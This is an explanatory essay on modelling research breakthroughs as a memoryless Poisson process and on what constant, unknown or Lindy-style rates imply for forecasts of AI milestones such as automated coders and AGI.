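# Research breakthroughs as a memoryless waiting process, and what that implies for forecasting AI milestones

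## What a memoryless waiting process is

A memoryless waiting process is a mathematical model of events that arrive at random but at a steady average rate. It is memoryless because the time already spent waiting has no bearing on the time still to wait. Physicists use the model for radioactive decay, and engineers use it for calls reaching a telephone switchboard. Some people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to research breakthroughs, meaning advances large enough to change what a field can do or to lift progress above its earlier trend. People disagree about how large an advance must be to count, but the arithmetic is the same for any threshold and only the inputs change.

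The model is simple enough to work through by hand. People who object to forecasts based on it usually start by rejecting one of its assumptions, so it helps to state the assumptions exactly.

### A die rolled once a year

Suppose someone rolls a fair ten-sided die every New Year's Day. A 1 means the year brings a breakthrough, and any other number means it does not. The chance of a breakthrough is 10% each year, so breakthroughs come once a decade on average.

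Suppose nine years go by without a 1. This happens to nearly four in ten people who start rolling, since 0.9⁹ is about 0.39. The chance of rolling a 1 in the tenth year is still 10%, because the die still has ten faces and only one of them is a 1.

The expected wait takes one more line. Call it E, counted in rolls. The next roll always costs a year, and nine times in ten it leaves the roller exactly where they were before, so E = 1 + 0.9E, which gives E = 10. Nothing in that equation refers to earlier rolls. Someone about to make a first roll can expect to wait ten years, and so can someone with nine failures behind them, whose breakthrough will then come in year 19 on average. (The roller knows how many sides the die has. Nobody knows the true rate of breakthroughs, and that changes what a long wait can teach.)

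### From yearly rolls to continuous time

Real breakthroughs can come on any day of the year, so the yearly roll can be replaced with a monthly roll of a 120-sided die or a daily roll of a 3,650-sided one. The average stays at one per decade while the possible dates get closer together. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of university lecture notes, refines the process in the same way, repeatedly halving the time slot and the chance per slot. It proves that, in the limit, the number of arrivals in any period follows the pattern of a Poisson process, the continuous-time version of the die.

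Write λ for the rate, the expected number of breakthroughs per year, so that one per decade is λ = 0.1. If each year has n slots and each slot has a chance λ/n, the chance of getting through t years with no breakthrough is (1 − λ/n)^(nt). As n grows, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. For a waiting time T, then:

P(T > t) = e^(−λt)

Waiting times that follow this rule have an exponential distribution. The mean time between breakthroughs is 1/λ, or ten years when λ = 0.1.

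Replacing the yearly die with this process slightly lowers the chance of at least one breakthrough within a year, from 10% to 9.5%. The expected count is still 0.1 per year, but about one year in 200 now brings two or more breakthroughs, which the die did not allow, so the same expected count is spread over slightly fewer years.

A Poisson process rests on three assumptions: a constant rate, independence, and one event at a time. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011) set these out for the appearance of technological civilisations in the galaxy, in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*. A constant rate means that the expected number of events in a period depends only on the period's length, not its date. For research, this would make a breakthrough as likely in a year in the 1970s as in a year in the 2020s. Independence means that the count in one period has no influence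 on the count in another. Glade and his co-authors concede that their own case may violate this, since the discovery of one long-lived civilisation could affect how long others last and so bunch them in time. Research discoveries may well cluster too, since one breakthrough can open the way to the next.

The rule of one event at a time means a forecaster has to decide what counts as one event. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe a stream in which arrivals always come in pairs, and the pairs arrive at random. The stream has a constant rate, and the numbers of arrivals in separate periods are independent, but it is a Poisson process only if each pair counts as one event. Similarly, when five papers announce versions of one idea in the same month, a forecaster has to decide whether to count them as one event or five.

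One reason to expect research to behave this way is that many independent streams of events, each contributing only a small share of the total, often combine into something close to a Poisson process. This can happen even when the individual streams are not Poisson processes. Hundreds of research groups working on separate problems, each succeeding very rarely, could therefore produce a memoryless flow of successes between them. But this argument assumes the groups are independent, and groups that read one another's papers and train models on the same chips are only partly independent.

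With a fixed and known λ, the three assumptions make up the constant-rate model. Statisticians call it a homogeneous Poisson process.

### Why the past wait drops out

Suppose that s years have gone by without a breakthrough. The chance of waiting at least t years more is:

P(T > s + t | T > s) = P(T > s + t) / P(T > s)

= e^(−λ(s + t)) / e^(−λs) = e^(−λt) = P(T > t)

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. In the second line, s cancels, leaving the chance of waiting t years from a fresh start.

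*Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (Trotta, 2017) gives the example of London buses that arrive at random, five an hour on average. A passenger who has just missed one has a 29% chance of waiting more than 15 minutes for the next. If those 15 minutes pass with no bus, the chance of waiting more than another 15 is still 29%.

The converse is also true. Random Services' *The Exponential Distribution*, an online probability text, shows that the exponential is the only memoryless distribution of waiting times in continuous time. Memorylessness requires the chance of waiting more than s + t years to equal the chance of waiting more than s years multiplied by the chance of waiting more than t years, and only exponential decay has this property. A forecaster who holds that the past wait never matters must therefore use an exponential distribution.

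### One breakthrough per decade in numbers

With λ = 0.1, the formula gives these chances:

| Years from today | Chance of at least one breakthrough | Chance of none yet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 26% | 74% |
| 5 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 63% | 37% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 30 | 95% | 5% |

"Today" can be any day, so a forecaster who has waited nine years for a breakthrough uses the same table as one who saw a breakthrough last week.

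With an average wait of ten years, the chance of an arrival within ten years is 63%, as the table shows, rather than the 50% many people would guess. NIST's *Exponential*, a reference page from the US standards agency, gives the same chance that a component with an average life of 100 hours will fail by hour 100. The figure holds at every rate, because the chance of an arrival within one average interval is always 1 − e^(−1). The chance reaches 50% earlier, at the median wait of 0.693/λ, or 6.9 years here.

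The mean wait is longer than the median because no wait can be shorter than zero, while some are very long. Most waits end before the ten-year mean, but a quarter last more than 13.9 years, and that quarter accounts for about 60% of all the years spent waiting.

At a rate of one breakthrough every ten years, the middle 90% of waits last between about six months and 30 years. The upper end is 58 times the lower end, and this ratio is the same for every λ. Doubling the rate to one breakthrough every five years halves both ends, to roughly three months and 15 years.

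The most likely year for the next breakthrough is always the coming one. Its chance is 9.5%, against 8.6% for the year after and 3.9% for the tenth year from now. The chance of a breakthrough in any given year stays at 9.5%, but the next one can fall in the tenth year only if the first nine bring none, and longer runs without a breakthrough are less likely.

### Constant, rising and falling hazard

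Those shrinking yearly figures are easy to confuse with the hazard, which stays constant in this model. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the rate at this instant and may be different at the next. The formula is h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the chance that the event has happened by time t and f(t) is the probability density at t. For the exponential distribution, h(t) = λe^(−λt) / e^(−λt) = λ, and having a constant hazard is equivalent to being memoryless.

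Radioactive decay is the standard example. An unstable atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next hour than an atom of the same kind that formed this morning.

Machine parts wear out, so their hazard rises with age, and an old part that still works is likely to fail sooner than a new one. The NIST handbook gives the example of a car's fuel pump that runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years. Under the handbook's model, the hazard works out to about 5% a year when the pump is one year old and about 11% a year when it is five.

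The hazard of closing falls as a new business ages. In Bureau of Labor Statistics data on US private-sector establishments born in March 2013, 20.4% closed in the first year, and 34.7% were still open after ten years. If the first-year hazard had persisted, only about 10% would have survived ten years. The hazard averaged about 9% a year over the remaining nine years, less than half the first-year rate.

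The same object can pass through all three shapes. Engineers describe this with a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high because of defects, stays flat for a long time, and then rises as the parts wear out. According to the handbook, most systems spend most of their lives on the flat stretch, which is why engineers so often use the exponential distribution for things that eventually wear out. It assumes a constant hazard, which can be a good approximation for the flat stretch but not for the object's whole life.

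How the hazard changes over time determines what a long wait for a breakthrough implies about the time remaining. The MIT notes use a bus as an example. If buses come exactly every 16 minutes, a passenger who has waited 15 minutes knows that one will arrive within the next minute. If the bus often breaks down, the same 15 minutes suggest that the remaining wait will probably be very long. The time already waited gives no information about the remaining wait only if the hazard is constant.

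### Misreading "once a decade"

Hydrologists describe floods by the average number of years between them, so they have spent years correcting misunderstandings of this kind of average. The US Geological Survey's explainer *100 year flood* translates a ten-year interval into a 10% chance in any given year and a 100-year interval into a 1% chance, and stresses that "100-year" floods can happen two years in a row. EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* reports one researcher's view that the wording may confuse people more than it helps them.

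Events in a memoryless process are unevenly spaced, even when the rate is constant. If breakthroughs arrive at an average rate of one per decade, a given decade has a 37% chance of having none, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. A century will have three or four empty decades on average. About one breakthrough in ten will be followed by another within a year, and about one in seven will be followed by a gap of more than 20 years. A historian might see golden ages and long stagnations in such a record, although the rate never changed.

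In a memoryless process, a long wait does not make a breakthrough "due". If gaps average ten years and nine have passed, the expected remaining wait is still ten years, so a gap that has reached nine years will last 19 on average. The next breakthrough doesn't have to come soon to keep the long-run average at ten, because many other gaps last only a year or two. Similarly, a breakthrough last year does not make another one less likely this year.

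If gaps average ten years, the expected wait from a randomly chosen day is also ten years, even though part of the current gap has usually passed already. This is possible because long gaps cover more of the calendar than short ones, so a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall inside a long gap. In a stream that has been running for a long time, the gap around such a day lasts 20 years on average, with an average of ten years before that day and ten after it.

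## The constant-rate view: what one breakthrough per decade implies for AI forecasts

A forecaster using the constant-rate model might assume that AI gets one major breakthrough per decade on average. That gives a 9.5% chance of a breakthrough in the coming year, and if none occurs, the chance for the following year is still 9.5%. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* described the idea informally. The contributor expected ordinary progress to make some dates more likely than others for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people). But if AGI needed a major scientific breakthrough, the contributor thought no date would stand out, because the breakthrough "could've happened yesterday".

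### Why forecasters assume a constant rate

The constant-rate model suits a field in which many mostly independent groups try many things and few attempts succeed. A forecaster can then use one rate for the whole field without knowing which group is ahead.

Breakthroughs are also hard to predict. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish "grind", which is progress that takes hard work and money, from "insight", which is progress that needs new and unexpected ideas. People estimate grind tolerably well because they have seen similar projects finish. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out near the announced date. People have no similar experience to help them predict insight. For example, mathematicians seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers, would be proved, although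 they knew exactly what they had to prove. Predicting AI breakthroughs should be even harder, because researchers don't know which ideas they are missing.

*SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique of a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, similarly objects to forecasts that date particular advances. It argues that people have been doing all kinds of deep learning research for over a decade, and that it is extremely difficult to guess when any one kind will succeed. A forecaster who uses a constant rate accepts this difficulty and doesn't try to guess which research will succeed when.

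At one breakthrough per decade, the chance of a breakthrough in the next year is about 10%, and the chance of none in the next 20 years is 14%. A confident forecast of either outcome may be right, but it needs evidence beyond the base rate, such as an unpublished result or a known obstacle.

Economists have long modelled innovation in the same way. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model, innovations arrive as a Poisson process, and each one makes the previous technology obsolete. The arrival rate rises with the amount of labour in research, so it is constant only while that amount stays the same.

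None of this gives a value for λ. *We're already living in a sci-fi world*, another LessWrong post, points out that "breakthrough" is a fuzzy concept and that measured base rates for AI breakthroughs probably don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a framework by the researcher Tom Davidson that includes uncertainty about the rate. It treats each calendar year as a trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. "One per decade" is usually a judgment about history, and the percentages derived from it are no more reliable than that judgment.

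### Greenblatt's argument about early 2027

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a base rate of this kind in November 2025. In March of that year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%.

Anthropic described powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. To make this checkable, Greenblatt reasoned that such a system could do virtually all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously falls short of this at the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false.

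Greenblatt doubted Anthropic's date mainly because of a trend tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. The trend implied that this length would reach about 16 hours by the end of 2026. On Greenblatt's reconstruction, Anthropic's date required AI to have almost completely taken over research engineering by then. He thought closing the gap would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough that made progress much faster than the trend. Breakthroughs of that size, at least for automating software engineering, seemed to him to come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years".

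Greenblatt counts only breakthroughs that lift progress above the trend, because substantial advances helped to produce the trend in the first place. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend and then adds a bonus for each new advance of the usual size counts those advances twice. (He also expects the rate of trend-breaking breakthroughs to fall as the field grows.)

In the constant-rate model, the forecast depends heavily on whether breakthroughs come every ten years or every two. Greenblatt made his forecast about 18 months before the end of April 2027, which is where he takes "early 2027" to end. The chance of at least one breakthrough in 18 months is 14% if they come once a decade and 53% if they come every two years. If developers then needed a year to turn the breakthrough into powerful AI, it would have to arrive in the first six months, and the chances would fall to 5% and 22%. Greenblatt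 didn't derive his 6% this way, and he allowed some chance of reaching powerful AI without a breakthrough. Still, 6% is consistent with one breakthrough per decade and would be harder to defend with one every two years.

The argument is strongest if only a breakthrough can beat the trend, but events soon cast doubt on that assumption. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that many people in the industry had expected useful AI agents to require a major advance, such as continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. In late 2025 agents became able to handle sizeable software projects anyway. As far as he could tell, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles, and more data, computing power and reinforcement learning had been enough. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, so they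 had roughly reached the trend's year-end figure months early.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt also raised his own estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. His reasons included models that had beaten his expectations and demonstrations of AI finishing software tasks that would take people months or years. None of them was a trend-breaking breakthrough of the kind he had discussed in November. A low breakthrough rate is a reason to doubt only the routes to a milestone that need a breakthrough, and a milestone may be reachable without one.

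### 8% a year or 0.3% a year

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a breakthrough with a particular consequence, rather than the general rate of breakthroughs. In a comment reproduced in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested "maybe like 8%/yr", with a question mark after the figure, for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. One person replied that the chance was much closer to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027.

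If each year is one roll of a die, the two figures imply:

| Chance per year | Average wait | Chance within five years | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12.5 years | 34% | 57% |
| 0.3% | 333 years | 1.5% | 3.0% |

At Kokotajlo's rate, such a breakthrough is more likely than not within a decade, while at 0.3% a year it would be surprising to see one in a lifetime.

The commenter who suggested 0.3% a year didn't accept the forecast in the bottom row. A constant 0.3% implies a median wait of about 231 years, but the commenter's median date for advanced AI was well within the century, partly because they expected cheaper computing to help researchers find new ideas. The 0.3% therefore describes only a few early years of a process whose hazard rate rises over time.

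The two also disagreed about how soon a breakthrough would have an effect. The reply argued that a new method would probably require changes to the architecture of AI models, which developers could not make quickly. Two people could therefore agree on one breakthrough per decade and still give very different yearly chances, if one thought most breakthroughs would lead to superhuman coders within two years and the other thought hardly any would. At Greenblatt's rough rate, Kokotajlo's 8% would mean that about five in six trend-breaking breakthroughs lead to superhuman coders that fast. That looks high, unless such breakthroughs come more often than once a decade.

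### When a milestone needs more than one breakthrough

Suppose that a milestone needs k breakthroughs rather than one, that breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ, and that each one counts towards the goal. The total wait is then the sum of k separate exponential waits, which follows an Erlang distribution.

The formula follows from counting. In a Poisson process, the chance of exactly i breakthroughs in t years is e^(−λt)(λt)^i / i!. The milestone is still missing at time t if the count so far is anywhere from 0 to k − 1. Adding up those chances and subtracting from 1 gives:

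P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

If λ = 0.1 per year, t = 10 years and k = 2, then λt = 1. There is a 37% chance of no breakthrough and a 37% chance of exactly one, which leaves a 26% chance of the two or more that the milestone requires.

| Years from today | One needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 63% | 26% | 8% |
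| 20 | 86% | 59% | 32% |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 58% |

The average wait is k/λ, or 10, 20 and 30 years for the three columns. The medians are 6.9, 16.8 and 26.7 years. Even when three breakthroughs are needed, the wait varies widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 17 years.

The number of breakthroughs needed matters as much as the rate. At one breakthrough per decade, a milestone that needs two has a 26% chance of arriving within ten years. Doubling the rate raises that chance to 59%, and needing only one breakthrough at the original rate raises it to 63%. Yet forecasters argue about rates more often than they say how many breakthroughs they think are missing, and for AGI nobody has a good way to count them.

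Someone unsure how many breakthroughs are needed can average over the possibilities. Equal odds on one, two and three give a 33% chance within ten years and 59% within twenty. Nearly two-thirds of the ten-year figure comes from the case where one breakthrough is enough, so an argument that rules out that case weakens a short forecast far more than one that rules out needing three.

The same formula accounts for team size. If each researcher has the needed kind of idea at rate r, and N equally good researchers work independently, the team's rate is N × r. The formula then depends only on N × r × t, so doubling the number of researchers has the same effect as doubling the number of years. In the table, doubling the team moves a ten-year forecast to the twenty-year row. This multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 if the milestone needs one breakthrough and by four if it needs three.

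Extra researchers therefore increase the chance of success by the largest proportion when success is unlikely. At λ = 0.1, a milestone that needs three breakthroughs has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of arriving within a single year. Doubling the number of researchers raises that chance to about 1 in 870, more than seven times as high. A project that already has a 95% chance of success can gain at most five percentage points, however many researchers join.

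Real teams fall short of this. Researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, and their number changes from year to year. Some ideas also become possible only after others, but the Erlang calculation uses the same rate for the first and second breakthroughs.

### The lag after a breakthrough

People need time to turn a breakthrough into the milestone it makes possible. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020, but it didn't release ChatGPT, which turned that kind of model into a mass consumer product, until November 2022. Greenblatt guesses that the effect of a large breakthrough is usually spread over some period while developers work out how best to use it. They may have to collect new kinds of data and scale up a new type of training. If so, even a trend-breaking breakthrough may look like a bend in the curve of progress rather than a sudden jump.

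If a milestone follows its breakthrough by a fixed lag of two years, it can arrive within ten years only if the breakthrough arrives within eight. At λ = 0.1, with one breakthrough needed, the lag lowers the ten-year chance from 63% to 55%, the five-year chance from 39% to 26%, and the two-year chance from 18% to zero. It hardly matters over twenty years, where the chance falls only from 86% to 83%.

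Kokotajlo's estimate included a lag of a year or two between the breakthrough and superhuman coders, so the table based on 8% a year gives the chance of the breakthrough and overstates the chance of the coders. For superhuman coders to arrive by this route within five years, the breakthrough has to come in the first three or four, which has a 22% to 28% chance. The chance that they arrive within ten years is 49% to 53%.

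These figures assume that the needed breakthrough hasn't happened yet and that people would know if it had, but often they wouldn't. If the field takes two years to recognise a breakthrough, then at one per decade there is an 18% chance that one from the past two years has already been published or exists inside a company. If nobody can recognise the breakthrough until the milestone arrives, the lag between the two doesn't affect the forecast. Delaying every event in a long-running Poisson process by two years produces another Poisson process with the same rate, so the hazard is still constant for someone who sees only the milestones. A lag makes near-term forecasts safer only to the extent that people can recognise breakthroughs when they happen.

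### Forecasts that stay ten years away

If a milestone needs one breakthrough, and breakthroughs arrive at a known rate of one per decade, then until that breakthrough happens the milestone is always ten years away on average. A forecaster who said so in 2006, in 2016, and again now would have been right each time, even though the predicted date slipped by a year every year.

Ordinary work accumulates, so the time remaining should shrink as the work proceeds. A builder who reports each year that a bridge needs ten more years has either done no work or misjudged the job. In the constant-rate model, failed attempts don't bring a breakthrough any closer, so the same ten-year forecast can be correct every year until the breakthrough happens.

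A constant rate of breakthroughs justifies an unchanging forecast only while the number of breakthroughs still needed stays the same. If a milestone needs two breakthroughs, the forecast should start at 20 years and drop to 10 when the first one arrives. A forecaster who says "ten years" both before and after a breakthrough that everyone agrees was necessary has to explain why the number still needed didn't go down.

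People have long accused AI forecasters of this habit, and Armstrong and Sotala tested the accusation. They took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, and reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

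The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a spreadsheet column recording how people had arrived at their predictions was mistakenly used as a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that they still clustered 10 to 25 years ahead, though only 36% of the total fell in that range. The share was 54% among people working specifically on AGI and 27% among other AI researchers.

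A constant hazard could produce such a cluster if most forecasters believed in roughly the same rate, but that is a generous reading of this record. Armstrong and Sotala found that many predictions were based on little more than the predictor's feelings, and that experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. They also report a less flattering explanation, in which predictors favor dates about 20 years off because these are close enough to make their work seem important but too far away to be proved wrong during their careers. The cluster fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it which is right.

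Recent forecasts have not stayed a fixed distance in the future. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. (This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.) Under a pure constant-rate model, the three months between his forecasts would have pushed the date back by three months. He brought it forward by more than a year, mainly because measured progress on software tasks had sped up. Wiblin describes a wider swing, with many experts lengthening their forecasts during 2025 and shortening them again within months. These forecasters were following a trend, so they had new evidence to update on every few months.

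The most serious complaint against a constant-rate forecast is that it offers much less to check. If the average wait is ten years, 30 years must pass without a breakthrough before the chance of such a gap falls to 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. The model also predicts no signs that a breakthrough is getting closer. Greenblatt could publish estimates for 2026 and admit within months that some were wrong, while a forecaster relying on a breakthrough rate alone could have published only the chance that one would occur.

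Forecasters can shorten the test by applying the same rate to many fields. If 20 independent fields each have a breakthrough once a decade on average, five years should bring about ten. The chance of two or fewer would be about 0.3%, low enough to reject the rate. But this requires the fields to share a rate and the judges to agree on what counts as a breakthrough. AGI alone provides only one record, though a long one. If the average wait were 20 years, the chance of going from 1950 to 2012 without AGI would have been about 4.5%. With a ten-year average, it would have been about 0.2%. Someone who repeated "ten years away" throughout that period could have been right every time only by assuming that the rate was known, which was much harder to believe in 2012 than in 1950.

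## The view that a long wait is evidence about the rate

If a forecaster treats the rate of breakthroughs as constant but unknown, each year without a breakthrough is a reason to lower their estimate of the rate. Their forecast then depends on how long they have already waited, even though the process is memoryless.

Suppose a box holds a ten-sided die and a hundred-sided die. Someone draws one at random. Once a year, an assistant rolls it out of sight and reports only whether it came up 1. Before the first roll, the chance of a 1 is 5.5%, halfway between 10% and 1%. A ten-sided die will show no 1 in nine rolls about 39% of the time, and a hundred-sided die about 91% of the time. After nine failures, the chance that the assistant is rolling the ten-sided die has therefore dropped from 50% to 30%, and the chance of a 1 on the next roll is 3.7%. After thirty failures, these chances are 5% and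 1.5%.

The die has the same number of faces throughout, and only the estimate of that number changes. Engineers see the same effect in machines. As *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) notes, Frank Proschan showed in 1963 that a mixture of exponential populations has a decreasing hazard. He was studying air-conditioning failures in a fleet of Boeing jets. Each aircraft had a roughly constant failure rate, but the rate was higher for some aircraft than for others. In the pooled data, the systems that had run longest since their last failure belonged mostly to aircraft with low failure rates, so the hazard seemed to fall with time.

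### Averaging over an unknown rate

To do the same with a continuous range of rates, a forecaster needs a prior, meaning a probability distribution over λ that describes their beliefs before the wait begins. The gamma distribution is convenient because it keeps its form as evidence comes in. Its density is proportional to

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. Roughly speaking, a forecaster with this prior behaves like someone who has already seen a breakthroughs in b years.

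Now let T years pass with no breakthrough. A process with rate λ produces such a wait with probability e^(−λT), so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by that factor:

λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) × e^(−λT) = λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + T in place of b. The expected rate has fallen from a/b to a/(b + T).

For the chance of a further t empty years, the forecaster averages e^(−λt) over the new distribution. The integral of λ^(a−1) e^(−cλ) over all positive λ is Γ(a)/c^a, where Γ(a) is a constant that depends only on a. The average is the value of this integral at c = b + T + t divided by its value at c = b + T. The constant cancels, which leaves:

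P(no breakthrough in t more years) = ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^a

Unlike in the constant-rate model, T stays in the answer. How much it matters depends on how much evidence the forecaster had at the outset. The forecasters in this table all start by expecting 0.1 breakthroughs per year:

| Prior | Expected rate at the start | After 10 empty years | After 30 empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 10 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
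| a = 5, b = 50 | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| a = 100, b = 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| Rate known exactly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The constant-rate model is the limit in which a and b grow very large. People who agree about how breakthroughs arrive can therefore disagree about how much evidence a long wait provides, because they disagree about how well anyone knew the rate beforehand.

When a is 1 or less, the expected remaining wait is infinite because very low rates, though unlikely, produce extremely long waits. Forecasters who use these priors therefore quote the median wait.

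### Lindy's law

Set a = 1 and let b shrink towards zero, so that the forecaster brings almost no earlier evidence. The formula becomes:

P(no breakthrough in t more years) = T / (T + t)

This equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining wait is the time already waited. This is Lindy's law, named after a New York delicatessen where comedians reckoned that a show would last as long again as it had already run. The chance of an arrival reaches 25% after T/3 further years and 75% after 3T. The middle 90% of waits runs from T/19 to 19T, so the upper end is 361 times the lower end, compared with 58 times when the rate is known.

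Lindy's law can apply to things that do not become more robust with age, contrary to what many people assume. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that it also arises when the hazard is constant or even increasing, so long as there is a probability distribution over its size. A long wait can therefore justify a longer forecast even if the field of research has not become less fertile.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Lindy's law with two geysers. A walker who knows nothing about geysers passes one that, according to its sign, last erupted 100,000 years ago, and another that last erupted ten minutes ago. Under Lindy's law, the chance of an eruption within the next hour is about one in 880 million for the first and 86% for the second.

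Alexander reasons that the walker arrives at a random point in the gap between eruptions, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. More than t years remain only if that share is below T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t). The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning in the 1990s to estimate how long many kinds of things would last.

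The argument works only if the walker has no idea how long such gaps usually are. If the walker had read in a guidebook that the geyser erupts at random, once every ten years on average, the walker should use that average and ignore the sign. Alexander likewise recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance" and prefers to understand the process where possible.

### Laplace's rule and the length of a trial

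Pierre-Simon Laplace worked on a discrete version of this problem in the eighteenth century. He asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, for someone who knew only that it had risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After S successes in N trials, his rule of succession gives the next trial a chance of

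(S + 1) / (N + 2)

as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure. For something that has never happened in N years, the chance in the coming year is 1/(N + 2).

But research doesn't come in discrete trials, so the answer depends on what the forecaster counts as one. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, the chance that the next decade will also pass without an earthquake is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, or about 52%. With N equal trials in the decade, it is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter.

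The answers differ because each trial length implies a different starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever its length. With ten-year trials, the chance of an earthquake in the first decade is 50%. With yearly trials, it is 50% in the first year and 91% in the first decade, and with daily trials it is 50% on the first day. Trial length matters less when the record is long. After 64 years without a success, the chance of one in the next 16 years is 19.8% with yearly trials and 20.0% with monthly trials.

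Sevilla and Erdil look for a prior that stays the same when the unit of time changes. If f is the prior density and c converts one unit into another, this requires c·f(cλ) = f(λ), which is true only when f(λ) is proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives the range from 0.01 to 0.1 breakthroughs per year the same weight as the range from 0.1 to 1. In the gamma formula, it corresponds to a = 0 and b = 0. Its total weight is infinite, so it isn't a true probability distribution, but updating it on at least one success makes it one. After S successes in T years, the chance of no successes in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−S).

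With no successes, the exponent is zero and the formula would make a success impossible. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary success, which leads to this recommendation:

- If the forecaster fixed the period T in advance, the chance of no success in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)).
- If the period starts at the first recorded success, the chance is (1 + t/T)^(−S), because a record chosen in this way always begins with a success, and that success therefore carries no information about the rate.

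Both versions can reduce to Lindy's law. The first does so when no success has occurred during the period, and the second when the only success is the one from which the period is measured.

A longer record makes the latest gap much less important. Suppose a forecaster counts seven breakthroughs in a fixed period of 70 years. The formula gives a 66% chance of another within ten years. If a decade then passes with none, the chance for the following decade is 61%. Under Lindy's law, by contrast, ten empty years after a breakthrough cut the yearly hazard to a tenth of what it was after one year. If the rate is constant but unknown, the forecast depends only on the number of breakthroughs and the total time observed. A forecaster who could have counted earlier breakthroughs but uses Lindy's law instead ignores the evidence they provide about the rate.

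Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, estimates too high a rate when the record is still short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The imaginary success it adds makes low rates look unlikely before there is evidence against them.

### Nine years since the transformer

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, applies Lindy's law to AI breakthroughs. Alexander was replying to people who think language models can never become AGI without a "new paradigm" and conclude that AGI must be far away. He argues that this conclusion doesn't follow even if they are right about language models.

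Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Nine years had passed, so Alexander put the median wait for another advance of that size at nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gave a median of sixteen years and a 25% chance within five. This closely matches the formula, which gives a 25% chance within a third of the time already elapsed, or 3 and 5.3 years. On these figures, someone who thinks AGI needs one more such advance should take seriously the possibility that it comes by about 2030.

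One breakthrough per decade gives nearly the same forecast for the next few years:

| Years from 2026 | Lindy's law after a nine-year wait | Constant rate, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 36% | 39% |
| 10 | 53% | 63% |
| 20 | 69% | 86% |
| 30 | 77% | 95% |

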